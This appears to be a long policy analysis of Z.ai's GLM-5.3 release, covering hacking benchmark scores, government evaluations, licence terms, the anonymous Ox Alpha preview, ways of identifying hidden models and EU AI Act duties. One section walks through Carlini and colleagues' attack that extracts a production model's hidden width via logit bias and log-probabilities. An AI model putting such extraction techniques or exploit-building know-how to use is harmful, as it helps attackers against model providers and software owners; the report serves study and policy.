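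The GLM-5.3 score that drew the most attention was 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and trigger known flaws in source code. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 83.8 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.6. GLM-5.3's lead is almost no evidence that it is better at this task, because a score of this size on the test's 1,507 tasks has a standard error of about 0.9 points. All eight models in Z.ai's comparison scored between 77 and 85 percent, so CyberGym barely separates strong models.

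ExploitBench, the test with 41 Chrome browser flaws that UK AISI and CAISI had used on Kimi K3, separates the models much better. GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent, against 24.4 for GLM-5.2, 32.2 for Kimi K3, 76.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78.0 for Fable 5. (Some accounts attribute the last figure to Anthropic's Mythos 5.) In about two months, Z.ai had closed more than half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and the best American models on this test.

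Z.ai's figures for GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 match those published earlier by the two government institutes. This suggests that Z.ai used the same scoring scale, though it may have copied the figures. The score for GLM-5.3 was Z.ai's own claim. It is also an average, so it doesn't show how many of the 41 flaws the model used to run arbitrary code, the most serious outcome. The government testers had reported that number as zero for Kimi K3.

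The early independent results measured other abilities. GLM-5.3 tied with Kimi K3 on a general index of ability. It came second to Fable 5 on FrontierSWE, a set of difficult programming projects, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*. UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3 within a week of its launch, but no government body seems to have published a similar assessment of GLM-5.3.

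Z.ai had also said publicly that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2. If this was true, the architecture was already public and hardware planning could start at once: the model had 753 billion parameters, about 40 billion of them active, in 78 layers. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, a review by the education company DeepLearning.AI, noted at the time that the licence and the training data specific to GLM-5.3 were still missing.

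### What UK AISI had measured in GLM-5.2

The shared base made tests of GLM-5.2 more interesting than tests of an old model usually are. UK AISI's July 2026 study *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* contains the most thorough ones. UK AISI compared the release date of an open-weight model with those of closed models that had scored about the same, and counted the months between them.

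The study used two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a website or breaking weak encryption. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. The tasks ranged from ones that a data analyst might manage to ones that need more than ten years of experience. Only eight were at the top level, so the study gives the least evidence about the most dangerous abilities. The second was a set of long attacks on simulated networks, including the 32-step attack that UK AISI later used to test Kimi K3 under the same limits.

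| Open-weight model | Test | Closed model that did about as well | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Anthropic's Opus 4.6, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | 32-step attack | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 32-step attack | None given; it did worse than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5 | Not given |

UK AISI concluded that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also rated the model level with Opus 4.6 at hacking. The open-weight models were cheaper too. A full-length attempt at the long attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2.

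UK AISI regards the result from the long attacks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. It also made no special effort to get the best possible performance from the open-weight models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

### How far GLM-5.2 predicted its successor

An outsider who applied the same gap to GLM-5.3, counting back four to seven months from 25 August, might have expected it to match a closed model from between late January and late April 2026. In April, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing. The estimate therefore ranges from a model weaker than Opus 4.6 to one of those two, which is too wide to be much use. UK AISI had warned that its result did not predict whether later open-weight models would repeat the April jumps.

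Z.ai's own scores show where GLM-5.2 was a good guide and where it wasn't.

| | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 753,329,940,480 | 753,329,940,480 |
| Licence | MIT | Z.ai's own, with a condition for large hosts |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7% | 62.5% |
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 77.2% | 84.5% |
| ExploitBench (exploiting browser flaws) | 24.4% | 54.4% |
| ExploitGym (building attacks), two-hour budget | 29 tasks | 105 tasks |

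The parameter counts are identical, which supports what Z.ai said about the base. Scores on expert questions and on finding known flaws rose moderately, but scores on exploitation more than doubled, probably in part because an exploit takes many steps and the model has to get nearly all of them right. In an invented example, a model that gets each of 20 steps right 90 percent of the time completes the whole chain in 12 percent of attempts. If further training raises its reliability to 95 percent per step, it completes 36 percent. Because modest gains in reliability can raise the final score this much, a predecessor's results are least informative about long attacks, which are what outsiders most want to know about.

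In UK AISI's study, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step attack and then stalled. UK AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or was unable to keep a long plan going. Z.ai then trained GLM-5.3 specifically on long tasks. If the problem was planning, this training may well have fixed it.

There was an earlier warning in the same model family. Vincenzo Iozzo's *Harnesses and post-training close the open-weight bug-finding gap* compared open-weight models at finding bugs and found that GLM-5.1 stood out, matching Anthropic's Opus throughout. GLM-5.1 has the same base as GLM-5, and the paper concluded that post-training matters more than architecture. Even Z.ai, which had the training recipe and both GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, was surprised by how fast GLM-5.3's skills grew, so outsiders could hardly have forecast that growth from GLM-5.2's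 scores.

The relationship between the two models also says something about GLM-5.2. In the notation introduced earlier, W can stand for GLM-5.2's weights and m for the extra training Z.ai gave them. GLM-5.3's weights are then m(W), so for any budget B large enough to pay for that training,

D(B) for GLM-5.2 ≥ the score of GLM-5.3.

The unmodified GLM-5.2 scored 24.4 percent on ExploitBench, but further training by someone with Z.ai's resources could raise that to at least 54.4 percent. This assumes that Z.ai started from the weights it published in June, as DeepLearning.AI's review describes, and not from an earlier, unpublished stage. Few attackers could match Z.ai's data and practice environments, but anyone who judged GLM-5.2 only by tests of the released version underestimated what a state, for instance, could make of it. After 25 August, nobody needed to pay for the extra training,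 because they could download the result.

GLM-5.2's scores did show the minimum that attackers already had, since its weights were still available. The more important comparison for marginal risk was with Kimi K3, which had been downloadable since July. GLM-5.3 scored much higher than Kimi K3 on exploitation and has about a quarter of its parameters. Z.ai published the weights mostly at 8 bits each, about 756 GB, so six of the 141 GB accelerators described earlier can hold them, compared with twelve for Kimi K3. At 4 bits, three would be enough. If Z.ai's scores are right, the release therefore gave attackers a model that was better at exploitation than Kimi K3 and needed less hardware.

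### The licence that came with the weights

Z.ai published the GLM-5.3 weights with its own licence terms, which follow the MIT licence closely but add one condition. During the delay, people had reason to expect a standard licence, because GLM-5.2 had the MIT licence and SiliconANGLE had reported that Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.3 under an open-source one.

*Latest open artifacts (#24)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) quotes the new clause. It applies to companies that run a model-as-a-service business and, together with their affiliates, take in more than $10 billion in any twelve months. Such a company must pass Z.ai's security review before using the model, or anything derived from it, commercially. Z.ai may "reasonably" determine what the review covers and how it works. The clause defines a model-as-a-service business with the same two exclusions as Kimi K3's licence.

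The threshold is 500 times Moonshot's $20 million, so it affects only the largest cloud companies. Brand and Lambert complain that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term that Chinese law does define, which leaves some doubt about which companies are covered. A second article with the main title *GLM-5.3*, by the company noze, notes that requiring Z.ai's approval formally keeps the licence outside the usual definition of open source, although it works like the MIT licence for ordinary businesses.

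The security review clause covers only the companies with the most staff and the most reason to monitor their users anyway, and exempts every smaller host. Moonshot's demand for a commercial agreement sounds like a weaker safeguard than a security review, but it has this problem to a lesser degree.

It also leaves out the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has a plain MIT licence and had already been available to the public under the name Ox Alpha. By 2 September, people had downloaded Flash 441,348 times and the full model 94,403 times, according to noze.

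If Z.ai had published the licence on 14 August, a large cloud company could have found out then that it needed a review.

### How a footnote changes the ExploitGym score

Z.ai's notes on how it produced its scores also came only with the weights. They are unusually detailed, giving the number of tasks, the software around the model, the time limits and the measures against cheating. They matter most for ExploitGym, in which a model must build working attacks on vulnerable programs.

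Z.ai had announced that GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks with a two-hour budget and 130 with six hours. Kimi K3 solved 36 and 70. On 18 August, eWeek could describe this only as a timed test. That makes it sound as if Z.ai gave each model two or six hours to work, and GLM-5.3 solved almost three times as many tasks as Kimi K3 in the shorter time.

The notes first supply the total, 869 tasks, so even the 130 are only 15 percent. They then explain that the hours are calculated. Z.ai worked out how long each model's output would take at a standard speed, which it took from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and added the time spent on other things, such as running programs. The speed was 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. If T is the budget in seconds, o the time spent on other things and v the speed, the number of tokens a model can produce is

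n = v × (T − o).

Leaving out o, which the notes do not give, this sets an upper limit on the tokens each model had.

| | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Most tokens in two hours | 828,000 | 288,000 |
| Tasks solved in two hours | 105 | 36 |
| Most tokens in six hours | 2,484,000 | 864,000 |
| Tasks solved in six hours | 130 | 70 |

On this reading, GLM-5.3 could produce nearly three times as many tokens as Kimi K3 in the same nominal time, so Kimi K3's six-hour budget roughly matches GLM-5.3's two-hour budget. With these budgets, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks and Kimi K3 solved 70, which reduces GLM-5.3's lead from a factor of 2.9 to 1.5.

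noze reads the same note differently, as meaning that all the models had an equal number of tokens. In that case 105 to 36 would be the right comparison. But equal tokens would require a single speed for all the models, and Z.ai lists a separate one for each, so the literal reading seems more likely. The wording is loose enough that only Z.ai can settle the matter.

The fairest comparison depends on what limits the attacker. For someone in a hurry who uses a hosted model, hours are the right measure. For someone who runs the weights privately, speed depends on their own machines, so the number of tokens is a better guide. If money is the limit, the original comparison looks roughly fair, because two hours' worth of tokens costs up to about $3.60 with GLM-5.3 and $4.30 with Kimi K3 at list prices for output alone. The cost of input could change this.

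The standard speed can also vary for the same model. DeepLearning.AI's review gives 90 tokens a second for GLM-5.3. At that speed, the two-hour budget would allow at most 648,000 tokens, over a fifth fewer, and the model might have solved fewer tasks with the same weights.

The notes give no speed for GLM-5.2, so outsiders can't check how much of the jump from 29 tasks to 105 came from skill rather than from being able to use more tokens in the time allowed. The ExploitBench result doesn't have this problem because that test limits the number of exchanges with the computer instead of the time. The notes also don't list the American models among those Z.ai itself ran on ExploitGym, so the American models' scores may come from tests with different settings.

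### What the delay achieved

Z.ai told outsiders more before releasing its weights than DeepSeek did with V3.2. It measured a dangerous ability, published the scores eleven days before the weights, and said the scores worried it. DeepLearning.AI's review describes those eleven days as a period of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, but the model card doesn't mention the partners, what they tested or what they found. The card also has no results for refusals or for any danger other than hacking. The technical report it cites, the GLM-5 Team's *GLM-5* (2026), dates from February, six months before GLM-5.3 came out.

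It is also unclear whether Z.ai changed the model. The scores in the model card are the ones it announced on 14 August. If the weights did not change after that, the promised strengthening must have been in the controls on Z.ai's own servers, which do not apply to downloaded copies. If they did change, the scores describe an earlier version, and nobody outside Z.ai knows how the published version would score.

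Users' comments don't settle this. One thread on the *GLM-5.3* discussion page at Hugging Face is titled "More refusals than 5.2". The title of another is a complaint about excessive safety, but its text is mostly about other faults, such as the model making things up and calling itself Claude. These users were also comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2, not with the version on Z.ai's servers before 25 August. CAISI had found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help with developing exploits, so there were many more requests that GLM-5.3 could refuse. Even a real increase in refusals would offer little protection against people who retrain the weights.

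A delay can also give a developer time to find a reason not to publish, but Z.ai's plan made this unlikely. A developer that might act on a bad result can't promise a firm release date. SemiAnalysis quotes Z.ai as promising the weights "in two weeks", and the company apparently named no result that would change the date. Altman, by contrast, gave no new date when OpenAI delayed gpt-oss for more safety tests.

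The best case for the delay is that it helped defenders. On the day of the announcement, Z.ai opened a public ledger of 2,436 flaws that its models had found in 269 open-source projects, including parts of the Linux kernel. According to Axios, Z.ai rated more than 1,000 of them critical or high severity. It also offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. This work is useful because it helps defenders find flaws before attackers do, but eleven days is a short head start. Security researchers commonly give a software maker 90 days to fix a single flaw before they publish it, and UK AISI considers even a gap of four to seven months a short time for defenders to prepare.

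How much this matters depends on how dangerous GLM-5.3 is, and people disagreed about that. Greg Brockman, president of OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai, linked to the model's launch page on 17 August and warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". DeepLearning.AI replied in its review that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to use any of the 41 browser flaws to run arbitrary code. That reply has the same weakness as the forecasts based on GLM-5.2, because it judges GLM-5.3 by an older model that scored 22 points lower on the same test.

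### Whether the delay served sales

A less flattering explanation is that Z.ai was advertising, since a company that calls its model too good at hacking to release is also promoting the model's ability. Z.ai promoted GLM-5.3 as "ready for cyber defense", launched its scanning programme on the same day, and was the main seller of access while the weights were private. It also needed the money. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence quoted by eWeek, called its commercial footing "completely unsustainable". Moonshot's identical eleven-day wait shows that a Chinese developer may withhold its weights for that long for ordinary business reasons.

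Some of the evidence suggests that Z.ai was not trying to protect its sales. It published the weights three days early, which a company with that aim had little reason to do. The $10 billion clause calls for a security review rather than a fee, although control over the largest rival hosts could also be commercially valuable. Z.ai's shares fell by nearly 4 percent on the day of the announcement, which shows that investors were unimpressed but not what the company intended. The early release also counts against the safety explanation, because it cut the promised testing period by about a fifth.

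Both motives were probably present, but outsiders don't need to know which was stronger if they can see what the testing produced. Z.ai could have made this possible with little effort. A one-page summary of what the partners tried and found, without the working exploits, would have shown whether the delay had a purpose. Z.ai could also have published a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights on 14 August, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Anyone could then have checked on 25 August whether Z.ai had changed the model since the tests.

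## Ox Alpha, a model the public tested before knowing whose it was

On 20 August 2026, while Z.ai was still withholding the weights of GLM-5.3, it put a smaller relative of that model on OpenRouter and on OpenCode, a platform for programmers, under the name Ox Alpha. Anyone could use the model, but Z.ai did not disclose its developer, licence or architecture. Six days later, Z.ai confirmed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash and published its weights. By then many users had correctly guessed the model's family, but they had no good way to tell its size and no way to know that they would soon be able to download it.

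### Six days without a name

The model's listing, OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026), described a reasoning model for programming and long tasks, with a context length of a million tokens. It attributed the model only to an outside provider that wished to remain anonymous. The model was free to use, and OpenCode said the provider could process up to 100 trillion tokens a day, according to NDTV Profit's *Mystery Solved*. News Anyway's *Z.ai Ox Alpha Model's Secret Run Breaks OpenRouter Records* (2026) reports that users processed about 23 trillion tokens with it on OpenRouter in six days, 2.3 times as much as with any earlier launch there.

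Ox Alpha had no official page, so people could mistake other files for the model. Someone uploaded files to Hugging Face that were supposed to be it. That page, *Ox Alpha*, described a model with about 800 billion parameters at 1.58 bits each, in 100 GB of files. Those figures are inconsistent, since that many parameters at that precision would take about 158 GB. The real model has 320 billion parameters, 18 billion of them active, as Z.ai stated in *Introducing GLM-5.3-Flash*, which also named the MIT licence.

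Z.ai had already tested GLM-5 anonymously on OpenRouter in February 2026, under the name Pony Alpha, before publishing the weights under the MIT licence. But other anonymous models stayed closed, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, according to *GLM-5*, a Hugging Face article about the GLM-5 launch. Users therefore can't tell from an anonymous preview whether they are trying a future open-weight model.

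### Working out the family

Users could benchmark Ox Alpha as they would any other model. It scored 87.5 percent on Kingbench, against 91.25 percent for GLM-5.3, according to *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha*. As with any hosted model, such scores give only a lower bound on the published model's abilities, and only if the developer publishes the same version.

The best clue to a model's origin is its tokenizer, which developers rarely change. Each tokenizer splits text differently, and hosts report how many tokens a request used. *Identifying Pony Alpha* (davedean, 2026) compared Pony Alpha's token counts for 17 strings with those of four known tokenizers. The host adds hidden instructions of unknown length to every request, so the test measured how much each string raised the count. A 15-digit string, for example, took 9 tokens with Pony Alpha and with GLM-4's tokenizer, 15 with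 Qwen's, and 5 with DeepSeek's and Llama's.

GLM-4's tokenizer gave the same token count as Pony Alpha on 16 of the 17 strings. Qwen's matched on 11 and the other two on 10 each. These scores are high partly because all four tokenizers matched on six of the strings, which therefore couldn't help tell them apart. GLM-4's one mismatch was on a row of emoji, which davedean took as a sign that Z.ai had updated its tokenizer for a new model. The conclusion was right, but the argument was loose, because if a mismatch can also support the theory, the comparison does little to test it.

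*Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) makes the comparison stricter. It uses 30 texts and calculates, for each text x, the difference between the counts of models A and B:

k(x) = count by B − count by A.

The score is the share of texts for which k takes its most common value. If the two models share a tokenizer and B has 12 more tokens of hidden instructions, k is 12 for every text and the score is 1. If only 21 of the 30 texts have the same k, the score is 0.7. Both examples are invented.

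Even a score of 1 shows only a shared tokenizer, which a company can reuse from another company's model. Harvey, a legal software company, built its Tenet model on Kimi K3. If Tenet kept the original tokenizer, as is usual, token counts would point to Moonshot rather than Harvey. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes two more sources of error. Short prompts can give matching counts by coincidence, and in the paper's tests three unrelated model families seemed to match until longer texts gave different counts. The platform between the user and the model may also alter the counts it reports.

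The Ox Alpha case shows how easily such evidence can mislead. Early comparisons pointed to Z.ai, but suspicion moved to Microsoft after a claim spread that the model used OpenAI's cl100k_base tokenizer. Developers had also guessed wrong about an earlier model, Hunter Alpha. When it appeared in March 2026, they were split between DeepSeek and Z.ai, as Intelligibberish's *Hunter and Healer Alpha* (2026) reported, but later reports named Xiaomi.

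A model's habits are a second kind of evidence of its identity. For *One Token Is Enough* (2026), researchers repeatedly asked 165 models on OpenRouter for single-token answers and recorded how often each model gave each answer. Using these frequencies, they identified a model's documented family 59.5 percent of the time, compared with 18.4 percent by chance. The method is better at checking whether a model is a particular known one. With all 40 tests, it wrongly accepted 7.3 percent of impostors and wrongly rejected the same share of genuine models. That error rate is low enough for checking one suspected model but too high for searching through many, because comparing an unknown model with 165 wrong candidates would produce about 12 false matches on average.

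The same check is also useful after release. Anyone who saved Ox Alpha's answers could compare them with answers from the published weights to see whether Z.ai had swapped the model, though a small amount of further training might not be detectable.

Dejan's *Ox Alpha is GLM* compared longer texts by compressing them. Two texts that share many phrases compress together into little more space than one of them alone, and this test linked Ox Alpha's writing to GLM's. The test can mislead, because a model trained on another's output can pick up its habits. Dejan also got Ox Alpha to call itself GLM by feeding its hidden instructions back to it. That is poor evidence by itself, since at least one user has complained that GLM-5.3 called itself Claude.

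Hosts seem to accept that these clues will get out. In *We Shipped a Stealth Model in 24 Hours Without Leaking the Provider*, Roo Code, a maker of programming tools, advises hosts to clean up error messages and identifiers that might give the developer away, but to expect users to discover the tokenizer and the model's habits. Roo Code says the realistic aim is to control when the announcement comes.

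### Guessing the size from speed and price

Knowing which family Ox Alpha belonged to did not reveal its size. It had less than half as many parameters as GLM-5.3, although *What we know about preview model Ox Alpha* reported the idea that it might be an upgraded version of that model because it could also handle images and video. SiliconANGLE's *Z.ai open-sources ‘Ox Alpha’ model as GLM-5.3-Flash* (2026) notes that Z.ai had changed the architecture.

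Speed and price can seemingly be used to estimate a model's number of active parameters. The obvious comparison was GLM-5.3, which has about 40 billion. If speed is inversely proportional to the number of active parameters and price is directly proportional to it, the estimates for Ox Alpha are as follows.

| Clue | GLM-5.3 | Ox Alpha | Estimated active parameters | True figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
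| Output speed on OpenRouter | 46 tokens a second | 26 tokens a second | 71 billion | 18 billion |
| Price per million output tokens | $4.40 | $0.25, after the reveal | 2.3 billion | 18 billion |

The estimate based on speed is almost four times too high, and the one based on price is about eight times too low. The model was free during the anonymous run, so there was no price to base an estimate on then.

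Speed depends on the hardware and the number of people sharing it as well as on the model. Z.ai ran Ox Alpha entirely on Chinese chips, had to work around their limited memory and bandwidth, and was serving a record number of requests. *Tested the model on coding with OpenCode and agentic work*, a summary of one user's trial, reports speeds of 4 to 60 tokens a second for GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter. The same calculation would put its active parameters anywhere between 31 billion and 460 billion. Price depends on what the seller wants to charge. GLM-5.3-Flash also uses a form of attention that needs less compute than its larger relative's, so it costs less to run than its size alone would suggest.

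### Measuring one dimension exactly

A more precise method exists for one part of the architecture. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how to find a model's width through its public interface. To choose the next token, a model first turns the text so far into a list of d numbers, called the hidden vector. The width is d. It then multiplies this vector by a fixed matrix W, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, to get a score for every token:

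scores = W × hidden vector.

A vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens, while d is typically a few thousand. Each list of scores is as long as the vocabulary, but for every prompt it is a mixture of the same d columns of W. The lists therefore vary in at most d independent directions, and someone who collects enough of them can find d by counting those directions.

Suppose a toy model has a vocabulary of five tokens, A to E, and d is 2. The two columns of W are (1, 0, 1, 2, −1) and (0, 1, 1, −1, 2). A tester sees only the five scores for each prompt, not the columns or the hidden vectors.

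| Prompt | Hidden vector (not visible) | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 2 | −1 | 1 | 5 | −4 |
| 4 | (4, 3) | 4 | 3 | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The scores for prompt 2 are not a multiple of those for prompt 1, so there are at least two directions. The scores for prompt 3 are those for prompt 2 minus those for prompt 1, and the scores for prompt 4 are the sum of those for prompts 1 and 2. Neither prompt adds a new direction, and no further prompt will. The tester concludes that d is 2. If d were 3, the third prompt would almost certainly have given scores that no mixture of the first two could produce.

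With a real model, the tester needs slightly more than d lists. Computers round numbers, so no list is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues therefore measured how much the lists varied in each direction and looked for the point where the variation dropped to almost nothing. On five of six open models, their estimate of d was off by at most one. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768 because the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions. The method gives a lower bound on d, usually a very tight one.

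The method also worked on five of OpenAI's commercial models, and OpenAI confirmed the results. Finding the model's width cost about $1 in queries for the small ada model (1,024) and about $2 for babbage (2,048). It cost $200 and $800 for two versions of GPT-3.5, whose widths Carlini and colleagues kept secret at OpenAI's request.

### What providers withdrew, and what the width leaves out

No commercial service known to Carlini and colleagues returned the full list of scores. They reconstructed it from two features that OpenAI offered. One was the log-probabilities of the five likeliest tokens, which are the logarithms of the chances the model gives them. The other was the "logit bias", a setting that lets a user raise or lower the score of a chosen token. Adding a large bias β to token i pushes it into the top five, next to a reference token R that was already there. If y stands for a reported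 log-probability and z for an original score, then

z(i) − z(R) = y(i) − y(R) − β.

Each query reveals four scores in this way, relative to R. Repeating it across the vocabulary gives the whole list.

OpenAI had already stopped returning log-probabilities for the tokens of the user's own prompt, which would have made the method cheaper. After Carlini and colleagues warned the companies, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. They suggest banning requests that use both bias and log-probabilities, or replacing the bias with a list of forbidden tokens. Withdrawing only the log-probabilities isn't enough, because slower versions of the attack need only the bias. A provider can also add false dimensions, which made GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide in one demonstration. The method is therefore exact only when a host provides the necessary outputs and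 doesn't disguise them. The people who investigated Ox Alpha seem to have relied on the rougher clues.

Even with the correct width, d, they could have inferred little about who could run the model. Wider models tend to be larger, but they couldn't have worked out the number of layers from the width or, in a mixture-of-experts model, the number of experts. Two mixture-of-experts models could have the same width and number of layers, but 64 experts per layer in one and 256 in the other. If the experts are the same size and make up most of the parameters, the second model needs nearly four times as much memory. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method beyond the final layer.

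The rest of Ox Alpha's design became clear only when Z.ai published the weights. Raschka then counted 34 layers with one kind of attention and 11 with another in *GLM-5.3-Flash Architecture Notes*. Anyone could also calculate from the total of 320 billion parameters that the weights take up 160 GB at 4 bits each, which fits on two of the 141 GB accelerators described earlier.

### Whether anonymous testing helps

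Trillions of tokens of real use can reveal faults that a few invited testers would miss, and Z.ai says it wanted this feedback. Users also judged the model without knowing its brand or country. Some guessed it was Microsoft's and others Google's, so they can't all have been rating it higher or lower because they thought it was Chinese. The publicity was also valuable to Z.ai, whose shares rose more than 12 percent in the trading session after it said the model was its own. Patrick Collison, who called the model "very impressive", was not a disinterested judge, because he runs Stripe, which had agreed to buy OpenRouter the day before Ox Alpha appeared.

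Popular use is also the wrong kind of testing for judging misuse. People mostly tried Ox Alpha on programming and other ordinary work. OpenRouter's *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026) forbids users to reverse engineer an anonymous model, bypass its safety measures, create malicious code with it or publish confidential technical information about its performance. This version dates from 14 September, after Ox Alpha's run, but it covers later anonymous models. Taken literally, it rules out most of what UK AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3. A tester who found something alarming would have no developer to report it to, since OpenRouter disclaims responsibility for these models and need not name their makers.

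Testing the model also put users' privacy at risk. According to the listing, the provider kept users' prompts and the model's answers but did not train on them. Le Recul's *Une IA anonyme a récolté le code de milliers de développeurs* reports that a viral video nevertheless claimed nobody kept any data, and that thousands of developers sent in code, documents and business data. They couldn't know which company held it or which country's laws applied. Safety testers have another reason to hold back, because a private set of dangerous questions is much less useful once an unknown developer has a copy.

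OpenRouter could reduce these problems without naming the developer by stating in the listing whether the developer intends to publish the weights, and by passing on safety reports. Stating the intention to publish would matter most for a model like Ox Alpha. With Kimi K3, government testers had a release date to work towards. Ox Alpha was open to the public for six days, but Z.ai named itself and published the weights on the same day, so nobody outside the company could have known in time that this was a model to test before its release.

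## EU duties that depend on licence, architecture and training compute

While Ox Alpha was anonymous, a European company that wanted to build on it could not work out which documents its developer, Z.ai, had to provide under the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The requirements depend on the model's licence, whether its architecture is public, and how much computing went into its training, and Z.ai had not disclosed any of this.

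The Act covers developers anywhere in the world if they offer a model in the EU. Its rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, three days before OpenAI published gpt-oss. Models released before the rules took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

### What Article 53 requires

The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, gives the developer of a general-purpose model four duties. The developer must keep technical documentation, including evaluation results, and hand it to the authorities on request. It must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what the model can and cannot do. It must also have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content.

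The first two duties do not apply if the developer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. A separate article exempts the same developers from appointing a representative in the EU, which other developers based outside the EU must do. These exemptions do not cover models with "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

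| Duty | Exempt open model | Other general-purpose model | Model with systemic risk | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation, with test results | No | Yes | Yes | The authorities, on request |
| Information for companies building on the model | No | Yes | Yes | Those companies |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | The Act does not require publication |
| Summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes | The public |
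| EU representative, for developers based elsewhere | No | Yes | Yes | The authorities have a contact |
| Risk assessment, adversarial tests, incident reports | No | No | Yes | Mainly the authorities |

An open release shows a model's architecture but not the developer's own tests, although the exemption is based on the idea that open models are already transparent. A developer that qualifies for the exemption does not have to keep a record of its evaluations for the authorities or publish one. If V3.2 qualified, DeepSeek's silence about testing it would therefore not by itself breach Article 53.

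### Why the exemption is hard to judge in advance

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets these rules, although the EU's courts make the final decision on what they mean. To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let anyone obtain, use, change and pass on the model without paying. The developer may ask for credit and require people to share modified versions on the same terms. It may also check the identity of people who download the model, or forbid particular dangerous uses, as long as the restriction is proportionate and does not unfairly single out certain users.

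To qualify for the open-source exemption, a model needs public documentation as well as an open licence. The European Commission (2025) expects this documentation to cover at least the model's inputs and outputs, its abilities and limits, and what people need to build it into a product. A model whose weights are uploaded under the MIT licence with an empty model card would probably not qualify.

Until the licence and this information are available, an outsider can only guess which duties apply. The guess is unreliable even when the developer has a record of open releases. GLM-5.2 had the plain MIT licence, but GLM-5.3 turned out to have an extra condition. The licence can also shift duties onto other companies. If a developer clearly excludes use of its model in the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells that product in the EU becomes responsible for the model under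 the Act.

The Commission considers a model to be on the market once its developer first offers it in the EU, including through an interface. Nobody can download the weights during a hosted preview, so on a literal reading the exemption cannot yet apply. Mistral would then have owed the full documentation for Large 4 during its three-week preview, even if the licence that came with the weights later removed that duty. European companies that want to understand a model before its weights come out could therefore ask for the information the developer owes to anyone building on it, though the developer may hold back trade secrets.

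### The clauses for large hosts

The licences of Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Muse Spark Open all contain a clause aimed at companies that host models for others. The EU guidelines deny the open-source exemption to models whose licences require additional permission above a certain number of users, or a separate commercial licence for particular uses. They also count charging for use "over a certain scale" as selling the model, which ends the exemption.

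Kimi K3 fails this test fairly clearly. Its licence requires a separate agreement above $20 million in revenue, which has the same effect as a threshold based on the number of users. The rule about displaying the model's name is closer to a request for credit and might be acceptable on its own. Kimi K2 had only that rule, so the exemption may have covered K2 but not K3.

GLM-5.3 probably does not qualify for the exemption, because Z.ai asks hosts with more than $10 billion in revenue to pass a security review. The guidelines allow restrictions on dangerous uses, but this clause depends on the size of the company. Z.ai could make a weak argument that the review is the kind of safety measure the guidelines allow, and the Commission could reasonably accept it. GLM-5.3-Flash does not have this problem because it has a plain MIT licence.

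Meta's licence for Muse Spark Open would disqualify the model from the exemption, for the same reasons as Moonshot's, if it requires large hosts to get Meta's permission or pay. The Llama licence's limit of 700 million monthly users is almost exactly the Commission's example of a disqualifying clause. If Muse Spark Open is not exempt, Meta should have had its evaluation results ready for the authorities when it published the weights in October, even though it had not yet published the detailed report.

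Moonshot therefore has more duties under the rules than a developer that releases its model under Apache 2.0. The difference makes sense if the aim is to encourage open licences, but it has little to do with risk.

### Models trained with more than 10^25 operations

Once a model reaches a certain level of capability, its licence no longer affects which EU duties apply. Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", and so belongs in the systemic-risk tier, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps, such as a multiplication). The Commission can also place a model in this tier on its own initiative, whatever its training compute.

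A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Because companies reserve computing time well ahead, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run begins. The Commission could therefore know about a powerful open-weight model months before the public does.

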